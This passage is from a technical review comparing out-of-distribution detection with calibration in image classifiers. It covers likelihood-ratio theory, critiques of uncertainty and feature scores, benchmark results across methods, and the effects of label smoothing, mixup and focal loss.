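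A system can aim for both good detection and good calibration by using T = 1,000 for ODIN's detection score and another temperature for the confidence it reports, since both start from the same logits. But ODIN's AUROC is computed only from the detection score, so a high AUROC isn't evidence that the reported confidence is well calibrated.

### The best detection score involves no labels

Detection and calibration would differ even if we could compute both perfectly. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) describes detection as a test between two hypotheses, that an input came from the ID source or that it came from the OOD source. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, gives the best possible test, and Paplhám and colleagues use it to derive the likelihood ratio:

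r(x) = p_OOD(x) / p_ID(x)

No score has a higher AUROC than r(x). To prove this, let detector A flag every image with r(x) above some threshold τ, and let detector B use any other rule with the same false-positive rate. Both flag the same share of ID images, so the images that only A flags make up the same share of the ID source as those that only B flags. Every image that only A flags is more than τ times as common in the OOD source as in the ID source, while every image that only B flags is at most τ times as common. A therefore catches at least as many OOD images as B. This is true at every threshold, so the ROC curve of r(x) is never below another score's.

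The joint distribution of familiar images and labels is p_ID(x) · p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability of label y for image x. Detection depends on p_ID(x) and the OOD source, while calibration depends on how well the classifier's stated probabilities match p(y | x). If labellers began to disagree about a tenth of the images, the classifier would have to lower its confidence on them to stay calibrated, but r(x) would stay the same. A new OOD set would change r(x) but not the correct confidence on familiar images.

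Paplhám and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that predicts a curve from noisy samples. One region has few training points, and another is very noisy. A model using the best detection score rejects inputs from the sparse region, while one using the best score for avoiding prediction errors rejects inputs from the noisy region. They add that the best detection score changes when the task also includes classification, for example when a system should reject both foreign images and familiar ones it would misclassify.

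Knowing p_ID(x) perfectly isn't enough for the best detection either. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give an example with a single number x. ID and OOD values follow normal distributions with means 0 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. Then r(x) = exp(2x − 2), so the best detector flags large values and has an AUROC of 0.921. A detector that flags values with a low ID density has an AUROC of only 0.855, because it also flags large negative values, which almost always come from the ID source. A model that wrongly centres the ID values on −3 reaches 0.921 again, because only large values are then far from the centre.

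Li and colleagues found the same effect in the features of an ImageNet classifier. They fitted a Gaussian to each class, then gradually replaced the covariance matrix with one that has equal variance in every direction. As they did this, the Gaussians fitted familiar images worse and worse, but detection of new classes steadily improved.

### Do the usual scores measure the wrong thing?

Nobody can compute r(x) without knowing the OOD source, so detectors use a substitute. Li and colleagues argue that the common substitutes, uncertainty scores and feature scores, are fundamentally unsuitable because neither measures whether an image comes from a different source. An uncertainty score measures how unsure the classifier is about which known label to assign. A feature score measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images. Feature collapse affects both kinds of score.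 For example, a classifier that has only learnt to tell cats from dogs may give an aeroplane the features of a dog.

Two small experiments show how this happens. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, and it classified 95% of the test images correctly. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7, close to guessing. Another network, trained only on cars and trucks, classified dogs as trucks with nearly the same confidence as it had for real trucks.

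Their larger experiments use classifiers for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The OOD sets include ImageNet-OOD, a collection of images from other ImageNet classes. Uncertainty scores failed in both directions:

- Some familiar images have high uncertainty. Photographs that show several objects can have more than one correct label, and uncertainty scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60.
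- Some foreign images have low uncertainty. All the uncertainty scores performed about as badly as guessing on pictures of striped textures. Over 14 networks and three OOD sets, maximum softmax probability had an average FPR95 of 66.5%.

The photographs with several objects show that overconfidence can improve detection while making calibration worse. Suppose 80% of the ID images are clear and have a confidence of 0.98, and 20% are ambiguous and have a confidence of 0.50. Each confidence matches the accuracy for its group, so ECE is 0. If every OOD image has a confidence of 0.60, AUROC is 0.80, because the ambiguous images have lower confidence than the OOD images. If the classifier gave the ambiguous images a confidence of 0.98 as well, AUROC would rise to 1, but ECE would rise to 0.2 × 0.48 = 0.096.

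*When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar overlap in classifiers trained on partly wrong labels. Familiar images that they misclassified with low confidence had energies in the same range as foreign images, while the familiar images they classified correctly were better separated from foreign ones.

For feature scores, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on examples of both ID and OOD features to tell them apart. It still made errors on the harder OOD sets, and they treat these errors as irreducible. They also let the Mahalanobis detector use only the feature-space directions that worked best for each OOD set. This raised its AUROC by more than ten points on average, but the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals. You would need examples of the OOD images to know which directions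 to use.

Several common remedies didn't remove the problem:

- **More training data.** Li and colleagues measured epistemic uncertainty, the part that comes from a lack of data, in a three-class classifier. As they added ID images, this uncertainty shrank and detection got worse. The foreign images were just as foreign as before.
- **An extra "other" class.** They trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.
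- **Larger models.** The largest, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on images from the web, had an FPR95 of 56% on ImageNet-OOD with maximum softmax probability, compared with 83% for a small ResNet. The oracle still had an error of more than 5% on its features.

### How strong is the argument?

The experiments show that uncertainty and feature distance can fail as substitutes for r(x), but not that they usually do. Either can still be useful if it correlates with r(x). On the CIFAR-10 pairs in OpenOOD v1.5, several of these scores have an AUROC above 90. Li and colleagues themselves found that more accurate ImageNet classifiers generally detect foreign images better, and they recommend pretraining on many classes to anyone who uses a supervised classifier for detection.

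Some of the evidence is also weaker than it looks. A linear oracle doesn't set a firm limit, because a non-linear detector might separate features that a linear one can't. One language experiment tests a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, with SNLI, another dataset for the same task, as the OOD set. The model accepted about 95% of the SNLI examples, no better than guessing. But both datasets use the same three labels, so accepting SNLI examples, like accepting STL-10's cats and ships, is a mistake only if the detector should flag any change of source.

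Faulty benchmarks can also exaggerate the problem. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a benchmark whose OOD set included one of the classifier's training classes. Correcting this raised AUROC from 32.6 to 91.1. The paper still presents its result as complementary to Li and colleagues' argument, because it also found a gap between ordinary detectors and an oracle.

Du, Sun and Li (2024) prove in *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* that class labels can help detection under some conditions. They represent the training images as a graph linked by similarity, and labels strengthen the links within each class. This helps most when the foreign images are close to the familiar ones, as when a classifier is trained on two breeds of cat and the foreign images show a third. On CIFAR-100, labels improved AUROC by 12.3% for near-OOD sets and by 6.06%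 for far-OOD sets. Training on labels can therefore produce features that are useful for detection, but the proof measures separation by the error of a linear classifier on the features, much like the oracle, so it doesn't show that a detector without foreign examples can find the useful directions.

In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein trace the Mahalanobis distance's uneven performance across networks to large variations in the length of the feature vectors. They report that scaling all the vectors to the same length largely fixes the problem. However, the detector still can't separate dogs from cats if their features are the same.

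The best reply is to change the goal, as Averly and Chao (2023) do in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*. They propose detecting the inputs that a particular model can't predict reliably, whatever the cause. A detector should then reject an ambiguous photograph that the classifier gets wrong and accept a ship from STL-10 that the classifier labels correctly, so the classifier's uncertainty is relevant. A dog that the network confidently calls a truck is a failure under either goal. The new goal justifies using uncertainty scores, but not evaluating them by AUROC on dataset pairs, which ignores whether the classifier's answers are right.

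Li and colleagues are right that neither kind of score comes with a guarantee, but the same is true of any detector built without foreign examples, not only classifiers. Such a detector has to assume something about foreign inputs, because r(x) depends on them. The argument also affects research on epistemic uncertainty, which often uses OOD detection as a test. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) cites it as a reason not to evaluate its own uncertainty estimates with OOD detection, though it still reports AUROC for interested readers.

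### When would the two properties be linked?

Lowering confidence where training data are sparse can improve both detection and calibration. It helps detection if foreign images lie in the sparse regions and familiar ones rarely do. It also helps calibration on unusual images of known classes if the classifier makes more mistakes on them. SNGP aims for this with its distance-aware output layer. *VOLTA* (2026) describes another such method, Density-Softmax (Bui and Liu, 2023), as combining the softmax layer with a density function so that the class probabilities become uniform away from the training data.

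Ordinary networks don't meet this condition. Many use ReLU units, which turn negative values into zero. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Hein and colleagues (2019) that such networks can have arbitrarily high confidence on foreign inputs. Even a network that meets the condition can fail on foreign images that lie where training data is plentiful. A wolf may be so similar to the dogs in CIFAR-10 that neither density nor confidence drops. Calibration also requires confidence to fall by the right amount, while detection only requires it to fall below the confidence on familiar images.

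A stricter condition includes foreign images in the definition of calibration. Let π be the share of foreign images, count every answer on them as wrong, and let a(x) be the probability that the classifier's answer is right if image x is familiar. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the answer is right is

P(right | x) = a(x) / (1 + r(x) · π / (1 − π))

If a(x) is the same for all images, this probability falls as r(x) rises. A classifier whose confidence equalled this probability for every image would therefore rank images by r(x) and have the best possible AUROC. With π = 0.5 and a(x) = 0.95, the correct confidence is 0.94 for r(x) = 0.01, 0.475 for r(x) = 1 and 0.009 for r(x) = 100.

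The link weakens when some familiar images are ambiguous. An image with a(x) = 0.5 and r(x) = 0.01 is almost certainly familiar, but its correct confidence is 0.495, about the same as for a clear image that is equally common in both sources. An ECE of 0 is also a much weaker requirement than assigning the right probability to every image, since a constant confidence can achieve it on the mixed set. And an ordinary ten-class softmax can't output a confidence of 0.009, because its highest class probability is always at least 0.1. It would need an extra output for "none of these", and the experiment with the keyboards and porcupines shows how much that output depends on the foreign examples used to train it.

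## Do detection and calibration rank methods differently in experiments?

Experiments that measure both detection and some form of calibration usually rank the same methods differently on the two. The rankings differ most when the methods use different uncertainty scores on the same kind of network. They agree better across ready-made classifiers that all use softmax confidence. Much of this evidence is about how well scores rank errors rather than whether probabilities are calibrated, because many detection scores are not probabilities.

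### Seven methods on three dataset pairs

Postels and colleagues compared methods that need only one pass through one network, such as SNGP and DDU, with Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles of ten networks. The main advantage of the single-pass methods is speed. They measured 0.44 milliseconds per image for SNGP and 5.17 milliseconds for dropout with ten passes. They trained every method five times on CIFAR-10 with the same ResNet backbone.

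DUQ learns a centre for each class and measures uncertainty by the distance from an image's features to the nearest centre. MIR trains the network both to classify the image and to reconstruct it from its features, then fits a Gaussian to each class. DCU first trains the network to recognise altered copies of the same image, which encourages it to keep more detail, and also fits Gaussians afterwards.

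The first test was detection, with STL-10, SVHN and CIFAR-100 as the OOD sets. The second measured how well each method's uncertainty separates its wrong predictions from its right ones on CIFAR-10-C, whose corrupted images keep their labels. Postels and colleagues call this separation calibration. They couldn't use ECE because most of the scores aren't on a probability scale.

Their main measure is the relative area under the lift curve, rAULC. To compute it, you sort the N predictions from least to most uncertain. Let F(i) be the accuracy among the first i predictions and a the accuracy over all of them. Then:

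AULC = (1/N) Σ_i F(i) / a − 1

rAULC = AULC / (AULC of a perfect order)

A perfect order, with every right prediction before every wrong one, has an rAULC of 1. A random order averages 0, and a negative value means the order is worse than random. Suppose four predictions, from least to most uncertain, are right, right, wrong and right. The values of F are 1, 1, 2/3 and 3/4, and a is 3/4, so AULC is 0.139. The perfect order, with the wrong prediction last, has an AULC of 0.25, so rAULC is 0.139/0.25 = 0.56. Correctness AUROC for the same four predictions is 0.67.

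Postels and colleagues describe error ranking as a relaxed form of calibration, although a low ECE doesn't guarantee a high rAULC, or vice versa. In practice, rAULC closely tracks correctness AUROC. Mucsányi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between the two across methods on ImageNet.

These are the results for the seven methods that went through both tests:

| Method | AUROC, STL-10 | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | rAULC, CIFAR-10-C |
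|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.875 | 0.937 | 0.758 | 0.833 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.686 | 0.885 | 0.820 | 0.829 |
| SNGP | 0.726 | 0.925 | 0.861 | 0.766 |
| DCU | 0.725 | 0.992 | 0.921 | 0.706 |
| MIR | 0.752 | 0.916 | 0.840 | 0.697 |
| DUQ | 0.633 | 0.843 | 0.766 | 0.614 |
| DDU | 0.737 | 0.663 | 0.638 | 0.441 |

DCU separates SVHN from CIFAR-10 almost perfectly but comes fourth in rAULC. The softmax entropy of an ordinary network, which was not part of the detection test, has an rAULC of 0.708, so DCU ranks its errors no better than the simplest baseline. Dropout is sixth of seven at detecting STL-10 but second in rAULC, almost level with the ensemble.

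The Spearman correlation condenses such a comparison into one number. It is 1 if two rankings are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. For n methods, with d as the difference between a method's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

The correlation between detection and rAULC is 0.64 with SVHN as the OOD set, and 0.21 with either STL-10 or CIFAR-100.

Postels and colleagues repeated both tests with CIFAR-100 as the training set, but DUQ failed to train on it. Across the remaining six methods, the correlation between AUROC and rAULC on corrupted CIFAR-100 images is 0.37 when the out-of-distribution set is STL-10, −0.12 when it is SVHN and −0.14 when it is CIFAR-10. DDU has the highest AUROC of the six on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, at 0.764, and the lowest rAULC, at 0.339.

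Six or seven methods are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. If you treat the seven as a sample of all possible methods, an approximate 95% interval around the STL-10 correlation of 0.21 runs from −0.64 to 0.83, and the interval around the SVHN correlation of 0.64 also includes zero. Removing just one method, DDU, raises the STL-10 correlation to 0.49 and lowers the SVHN correlation to 0.43.

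### Do the dataset pairs agree with each other?

A low correlation between AUROC and rAULC is weaker evidence that calibration differs from detection if AUROC on one dataset pair also fails to predict AUROC on another. In the table above, the detection rankings for SVHN and CIFAR-100 have a correlation of 0.64, the same as the correlation between the SVHN and rAULC rankings. The correlation is 0.29 between SVHN and STL-10, and −0.25 between STL-10 and CIFAR-100. By this measure, rAULC agrees with the detection rankings about as well as they agree with one another.

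The overlap between STL-10 and CIFAR-10 classes is partly responsible. Dropout's AUROC of 0.686 on STL-10 may come from accepting ships and cats that the classifier recognises, which also gives it a high rAULC.

The ensemble's results are also odd. Five of the other six methods detect CIFAR-100 better than STL-10, by 9 to 20 points, but the ensemble detects it 12 points worse. Its two values would fit the pattern if they were swapped, though nothing in the paper confirms a mix-up. Swapping them would raise the correlation for CIFAR-100 from 0.21 to 0.64 and leave the one for STL-10 unchanged.

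Detection rankings are more consistent in the benchmark by Paplhám and colleagues, which includes fourteen methods trained on CIFAR-10. Its near-OOD set is CIFAR-100, and its far-OOD sets are those of OpenOOD v1.5, which include SVHN but not STL-10. The near-OOD and far-OOD rankings correlate at 0.92. For age estimation from face photographs, the correlation is 0.74. When detection rankings are this consistent, the choice of OOD set is less likely to explain a disagreement with another measure.

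### Why feature scores do poorly on errors

The three methods in the table that fit Gaussians to features, DCU, MIR and DDU, all have a lower rAULC than the ensemble, dropout and SNGP. Postels and colleagues attribute this to the scores not using the classifier's predicted probabilities. The location of an image's features contains some information about whether the prediction is right, but also much that is irrelevant to it. For example, a ship photographed from an unusual angle might be easy to classify despite having rare features, and a cat that resembles a dog might be hard to classify even though its features are common.

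SNGP was the only single-pass method with a higher rAULC than softmax entropy on both CIFAR datasets. By their account, it is also the only one that derives its uncertainty from the predicted probabilities. They recommend against relying only on feature distances or densities when calibrated uncertainty matters.

Mucsányi and colleagues found a similar difference between tasks for the Mahalanobis distance. It was better than any other method they tested at detecting OOD images, which were corrupted copies of test images, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On uncorrupted ImageNet images, it didn't separate right predictions from wrong ones. Its scores were also unrelated to how much people disagreed about an image's label, while almost all the other methods had a rank correlation with that disagreement of between 0.37 and 0.46.

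Its lead in detection comes partly from tuning, because Mucsányi and colleagues fitted it to detect the same level of corruption that they used in the test. When they increased the corruption by one level on ImageNet, ensembles outperformed it, and at the two highest levels it performed worse than an ordinary network.

DDU's low figures in the first table should be read with more caution. Its AUROC of 0.663 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN is far below the 0.916 of MIR, which also fits class-wise Gaussians, and the 0.912 that the Mahalanobis distance reaches on this pair in OpenOOD v1.5. DDU's result also varied widely across the five training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.073.

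Some of this may come from the set-up. Postels and colleagues chose each method's regularisation strength by its validation loss, which doesn't measure detection. They also scored each image by its single most likely Gaussian, while Mukhoti and colleagues, who designed DDU, add up the Gaussians of all the classes. The 0.663 is therefore weak evidence that DDU is a poor detector. DDU did come last among the methods that Mucsányi and colleagues tested on corrupted ImageNet images, with an AUROC of 0.675, but detecting corrupted images of known classes is a different task from detecting images of new classes, such as house numbers.

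The weakness at ranking errors also appeared when the networks had to label every pixel of a street scene. Postels and colleagues trained six methods on scenes from a driving simulator and then varied the daylight and the rain:

| Method | Correctness AUROC | rAULC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.854 | 0.818 |
| SNGP | 0.853 | 0.813 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.843 | 0.730 |
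| MIR | 0.744 | 0.619 |
| DDU | 0.467 | −0.038 |

On these scenes, DDU's uncertainty was slightly worse than a random order. SNGP was marginally behind softmax entropy on both measures, although the paper concludes that SNGP consistently beats it. No method was clearly better than the ordinary network, and dropout, which did very well on CIFAR-10-C, was clearly worse in rAULC.

More regularisation doesn't reliably help either. In an experiment with rotated handwritten digits, Postels and colleagues trained DUQ, DDU, SNGP and MIR at many regularisation strengths. Only MIR's rAULC clearly rose with regularisation strength (rank correlation 0.96). They suspect that relying on distances between images hurts the other three methods, because these distances mean little when an image has thousands of pixels.

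### Rankings by ECE

The first results here to include ECE come from Mucsányi and colleagues, who measured it alongside correctness AUROC and OOD AUROC for nineteen methods on CIFAR-10 and eighteen on ImageNet. They used one network design per dataset, tuned each method's settings and repeated the final training with five seeds.

On ImageNet, methods ranked differently by ECE than by correctness AUROC. Temperature scaling and the Laplace approximation, which replaces the last layer's fixed weights with a distribution around them after training, had much lower ECE than an ordinary network but about the same correctness AUROC. Their lower ECE is expected, because both use validation images to calibrate their probabilities.

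Two evidential methods, EDL and PostNet, had the best correctness AUROC, but this came with lower classification accuracy. Their networks output a distribution over possible class probabilities. Most other methods scored within 0.014 of the ordinary network, so very small differences determine their order on this measure.

Mucsányi and colleagues then correlated the measures with each other across methods. All the measures, including ECE, correlated with one another at least to some extent, except OOD AUROC. OOD AUROC was also the outlier on CIFAR-10. Because ECE requires values between 0 and 1, they used scores based on the largest class probability for this comparison. Distance scores with arbitrary units therefore can't fully explain why OOD AUROC differed.

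The choice of OOD images could explain some of the separation that Mucsányi and colleagues found. The corruption lowered the ImageNet classifier's accuracy by 27%, from 78.5%, so the classifier still got more than half of the corrupted images right. Accepting those images lowers the AUROC of a score that tracks errors, as it does with the ships in STL-10. A second dataset with entirely new classes doesn't create this conflict, so the separation might be smaller on CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

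They also compared the rankings on CIFAR-10 with those on ImageNet:

| Measure | Rank correlation, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet |
|---|---|
| ECE | 0.610 |
| Correctness AUROC | 0.515 |
| OOD AUROC | 0.368 |
| Accuracy | 0.220 |

The correlation between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet was at most 0.5 for nine of the thirteen measures, and the best method on the two datasets was different for nine of the thirteen. Even within detection alone, a method's rank on CIFAR-10 is therefore a poor guide to its rank on ImageNet. ECE was the most stable measure. Corruption also affected calibration differently on the two datasets. Mild corruption hardly changed ECE on ImageNet, and even improved it for EDL and for an ensemble whose members share most of their layers. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network and that ensemble became much less well calibrated.

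A much larger study confirms that ECE and error ranking are only loosely related. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, measured ECE and correctness AUROC for 523 trained ImageNet classifiers from public collections and found a rank correlation of −0.44 between the two. Lower ECE and higher AUROC are better, so the negative correlation means that the two measures moderately agree. *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2022), an earlier version with 484 classifiers, reported −0.5.

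Within families of similar networks, the relationship can be much stronger and can have either sign, so the result of a comparison limited to one family depends on the family. Among 33 ResNets, the correlation between correctness AUROC and ECE was −0.74, so networks that ranked their errors better were usually better calibrated too. Among 28 XCiTs, a type of vision transformer, it was +0.76, which means better ranking usually came with worse calibration. Larger XCiTs had better ECE but worse correctness AUROC, and the reverse was true in another family, DLA.

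Galil and colleagues also found that temperature scaling improved correctness AUROC for most of the 523 classifiers, but not for the ResNet of Mucsányi and colleagues. The fitted temperature may explain the difference, because classifiers whose AUROC improved tended to have a temperature below 1, and AUROC more often fell for those with a temperature above 1. Temperature scaling also raised the ECE of some classifiers, because it minimises log loss, not ECE.

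### Detection against regret

Paplhám and colleagues compared detection with a different property, regret. It is the part of a prediction's expected loss that a perfect model would have avoided. With log loss, true label probabilities p_k and stated probabilities q_k, the regret for an image is:

regret = Σ_k p_k · log(p_k / q_k)

If 90% of people call an image a cat and 10% a dog, even a perfect model has an expected log loss of 0.325. A classifier that assigns them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an expected loss of 0.551, and its regret is the difference, 0.226. Computing regret requires the true probabilities, which datasets with one label per image don't provide. Paplhám and colleagues therefore used CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and treated the vote shares as the true probabilities.

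The test measures whether a method's uncertainty estimate identifies the images with high regret. You sort the images by the estimate, keep the least uncertain ones and average their regret. Repeating this for every share of images kept gives a curve, and the area under it measures how good the order is. After rescaling, an area of 0 means the best possible order and 1 means a random order.

Regret is defined for each image separately, whereas calibration concerns the average over all images with the same confidence, so a calibrated classifier can still have regret. Suppose that in a two-class problem the true probability of "cat" is 0.9 for half of the images and 0.7 for the others, and a classifier outputs 0.8 for all of them. It is right 80% of the time and its ECE is 0, but its regret is 0.037 on the first half and 0.028 on the second. A classifier with no regret on any image is always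 calibrated, because it outputs the true probabilities.

The second difference is that the test scores the order of the uncertainty estimates, not the size of the regret. A classifier with badly wrong probabilities can score well if its uncertainty estimate is highest where those probabilities are furthest off. In this respect, the test resembles correctness AUROC more than ECE.

On CIFAR-10H, the regret test's ranking of the fourteen methods had a correlation of only 0.18 with the near-OOD ranking and 0.04 with the far-OOD ranking. Random variation between training runs can't explain these low correlations, since the regret test's rankings from two seeds had a correlation of 0.93. The choice of methods still could, because with only fourteen methods, an approximate 95% interval around 0.18 runs from −0.39 to 0.65.

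The correlation between regret and detection also depends on the loss and the data. On CIFAR-10H, it ranged from 0.22 to 0.53 with the Brier score or a loss that only counts errors. On a group of datasets with images of plankton, trees and other specialised subjects, the median correlation was 0.21 with log loss. On the face photographs, it was 0.64 for near-OOD images and 0.47 for far-OOD images. Detection and regret therefore rank methods differently almost everywhere in this benchmark, but the rankings are nearly unrelated in only some cases.

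Paplhám and colleagues also tested selective prediction, in which a system answers only when its uncertainty is low and is judged by its loss on those answers. On CIFAR-10H, the ranking of methods by this test had a correlation of 0.96 with the ranking by regret. The rankings are similar because the images with the highest regret in this dataset are nearly always those with the highest expected loss.

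This close agreement lets us extend the result from regret to ordinary prediction errors. If two rankings have a correlation of 0.96 and one of them has a correlation of 0.18 with a third, the other's correlation with the third can't exceed about 0.45. For far-OOD detection, the limit is about 0.32. The methods that best detected foreign images on CIFAR-10 were therefore at most moderately likely to be the best at avoiding losses on familiar images.

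Paplhám and colleagues scored every method by its estimate of epistemic uncertainty in both tests, which could exaggerate the disagreement between the rankings. Mucsányi and colleagues found that estimates of the ambiguity in an image were frequently better at detecting corrupted images than estimates of epistemic uncertainty, although in theory they should be useless for this. The detection ranking could look different with the best score for each task. Paplhám and colleagues took their implementations from probly, an open-source library. They report that the best method also changed with the task in a benchmark by probly's developers, which covers selective prediction, OOD detection and active learning (choosing which images to label next).

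### Whole models instead of methods

The rankings agree better when researchers compare trained classifiers that differ in architecture, size and training data. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, measured how well 525 ImageNet classifiers detect images of new classes. They took the new classes from ImageNet-21k, a larger collection, and excluded every class that overlaps with the 1,000 known ones.

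Each classifier had its own tests at eleven levels of difficulty. To build them, the researchers sorted the new classes by the classifier's average confidence on 150 images of each. They then selected groups of 1,000 neighbouring classes, from lowest confidence to highest, and tested the classifier on 50 other images of each class. At the hardest level, all the classifiers performed close to chance. One of the hardest new classes is the viceroy butterfly, which looks almost exactly like the monarch, a known class. Every classifier labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs.

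Accuracy on the known classes was the best predictor of detection, with rank correlations between 0.60 and 0.73 at all but the two highest levels. Correctness AUROC was second, with correlations between 0.4 and 0.5. Among the most accurate fifth of the classifiers, the correlation with accuracy fell to between 0.34 and 0.43, while the correlation with correctness AUROC rose to between 0.54 and 0.77. Correctness AUROC is therefore a fairly good guide to detection when choosing among the most accurate classifiers. If ECE was among the factors compared, it must have been a weaker predictor than correctness AUROC across the whole set, because only accuracy ranked higher.

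Two features of this study make the rankings more similar. All the classifiers used maximum softmax probability as the score for both tasks, and they get most familiar images right. A classifier that gives these images clearly higher confidence than all others therefore improves on both measures. This doesn't apply to ECE, which can get worse when those confidences rise. It also doesn't apply when one method uses feature density and another uses entropy, as in the comparisons by Postels and colleagues and by Paplhám and colleagues.

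The other feature is the wide range of quality among the classifiers. Better training can improve all the measured properties, which produces a correlation even if they have little to do with each other. Galil and colleagues found that knowledge distillation, in which a network learns to imitate another's outputs, improved detection more than the other training techniques they compared, at most levels of difficulty. In a companion study, they found that it also improved ECE and correctness AUROC the most. The same group of vision transformers led on all three measures.

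Within that group, however, a different model came first on each measure. ViT-L/32-384, a large model, was the best detector at every level of difficulty. Another large model, ViT-L/16-384, had the highest correctness AUROC, at 88.5. ViT-T/16, one of the smallest, was the best calibrated, with an ECE of 0.0054.

Ensembles do well at both detection and calibration more often than any other method. *What classifiers know what they don't?* (Belghazi and Lopez-Paz, 2021) introduced UIMNET, an ImageNet-scale test bed with eight training algorithms, four measures for known classes and three for unknown ones. In its tests, ensembles of ordinary classifiers and MIMO, a single network that learns to make several predictions at once, gave the best uncertainty estimates for both kinds of classes. In the experiment by Postels and colleagues, the ensemble ranked first in rAULC and on STL-10, and second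 on SVHN. Ensembles therefore often let you avoid choosing between detection and calibration, though ten networks need ten times as much computation as one.

The disagreement can persist even on the same classifiers. In both of their 2023 studies, Galil and colleagues tested Monte Carlo dropout with 30 passes and entropy as the score. Compared with ordinary softmax confidence, this generally detected new classes better, especially the easier ones, but consistently lowered correctness AUROC. Most of the detection gain came from the entropy, since the entropy of a single ordinary pass detected new classes almost as well.

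## Does improving one improve the other?

Comparing whole methods can't show whether better calibration itself helps detection, because the methods differ in many ways. A more direct test is to change one part of the training or the outputs and measure ECE and AUROC before and after. In such experiments, changes that improve calibration often improve detection slightly, but some make it much worse. ECE and AUROC are in percent in this section.

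### Label smoothing, mixup and focal loss

Ordinary training rewards a network for pushing the probability of the correct class ever closer to 1. Label smoothing, mixup and focal loss all weaken this reward.

Label smoothing lowers the target for the correct class and spreads the difference over all K classes:

target for class k = (1 − ε) · y_k + ε / K

Here y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With ε = 0.1 and ten classes, the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others.

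Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026), in *Calibration in One Go*, tested label smoothing with ε = 0.1 on two types of image network, using maximum softmax probability as the detection score. They averaged over five seeds and calculated ECE with ten bins:

| Network | Training set | ECE, ordinary | ECE, smoothed | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | SVHN | 3.26 | 6.81 | 94.78 | 80.58 |
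| ResNet-101 | CIFAR-10 | 7.38 | 6.37 | 83.97 | 72.17 |
| ResNet-101 | CIFAR-100 | 26.56 | 4.06 | 71.92 | 74.35 |
| Wide ResNet | SVHN | 3.63 | 7.01 | 93.26 | 80.74 |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 6.70 | 5.40 | 87.00 | 67.88 |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100 | 22.90 | 3.91 | 70.66 | 75.69 |

ECE and AUROC both got worse on SVHN and improved on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, ECE improved slightly while AUROC fell by 12 and 19 points. The paper doesn't name its OOD sets, so these AUROC values aren't comparable with those for the dataset pairs in earlier sections.

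The target of 0.91 explains the higher ECE on SVHN. The smoothed ResNet-101 classified 96% of the SVHN test images correctly, so if it had learnt its targets exactly, it would have been underconfident by about five percentage points. On CIFAR-100, the ordinary network was so overconfident that lowering its confidence improved its calibration a great deal.

The damage to detection seems to be greatest among images with high confidence. For ResNet-101 trained on SVHN, label smoothing raised FPR95 only from 34% to 43%. But FPR95 and AUROC together also show how often an accepted foreign image had lower confidence than a randomly drawn familiar one. This fell from between 85% and 94% with ordinary training to between 55% and 61% with label smoothing, not much better than guessing, probably because smoothing pulls all high confidences towards 0.91 and removes the differences between them. Smoothing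 doesn't always do this much harm. When Kalampalikis and colleagues combined it with their own training method, the SVHN network had a similar ECE of 7.44 but an AUROC of 93.80.

Label smoothing made ResNet-101 much worse at detecting images from other datasets, but testing calibration on corrupted images wouldn't have revealed this either. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, smoothing lowered the network's ECE from 20.68 to 11.39, so someone who looked only at ECE would have chosen the smoothed network.

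Mixup trains a network on blends of two images and their labels:

x̃ = λ · x_i + (1 − λ) · x_j

ỹ = λ · y_i + (1 − λ) · y_j

The weight λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If a blend is 70% cat and 30% dog, the targets are 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". Ni, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking*, warn that strong mixing can make a network underconfident.

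Focal loss keeps the ordinary labels but multiplies the log loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the predicted probability of the correct class. With γ = 2, the loss on an image falls to a quarter of its usual value when p = 0.5 and to a hundredth when p = 0.9. Becoming more confident about images the network already classifies well therefore reduces the loss very little.

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, measured the ECE of all three techniques on a ResNet-50, this time with ε = 0.05 for label smoothing:

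| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.36 | 9.19 | 5.54 |
| Label smoothing | 3.74 | 3.96 | 3.78 |
| Mixup | 1.74 | 5.40 | 3.30 |
| Focal loss | 1.81 | 1.77 | 1.57 |

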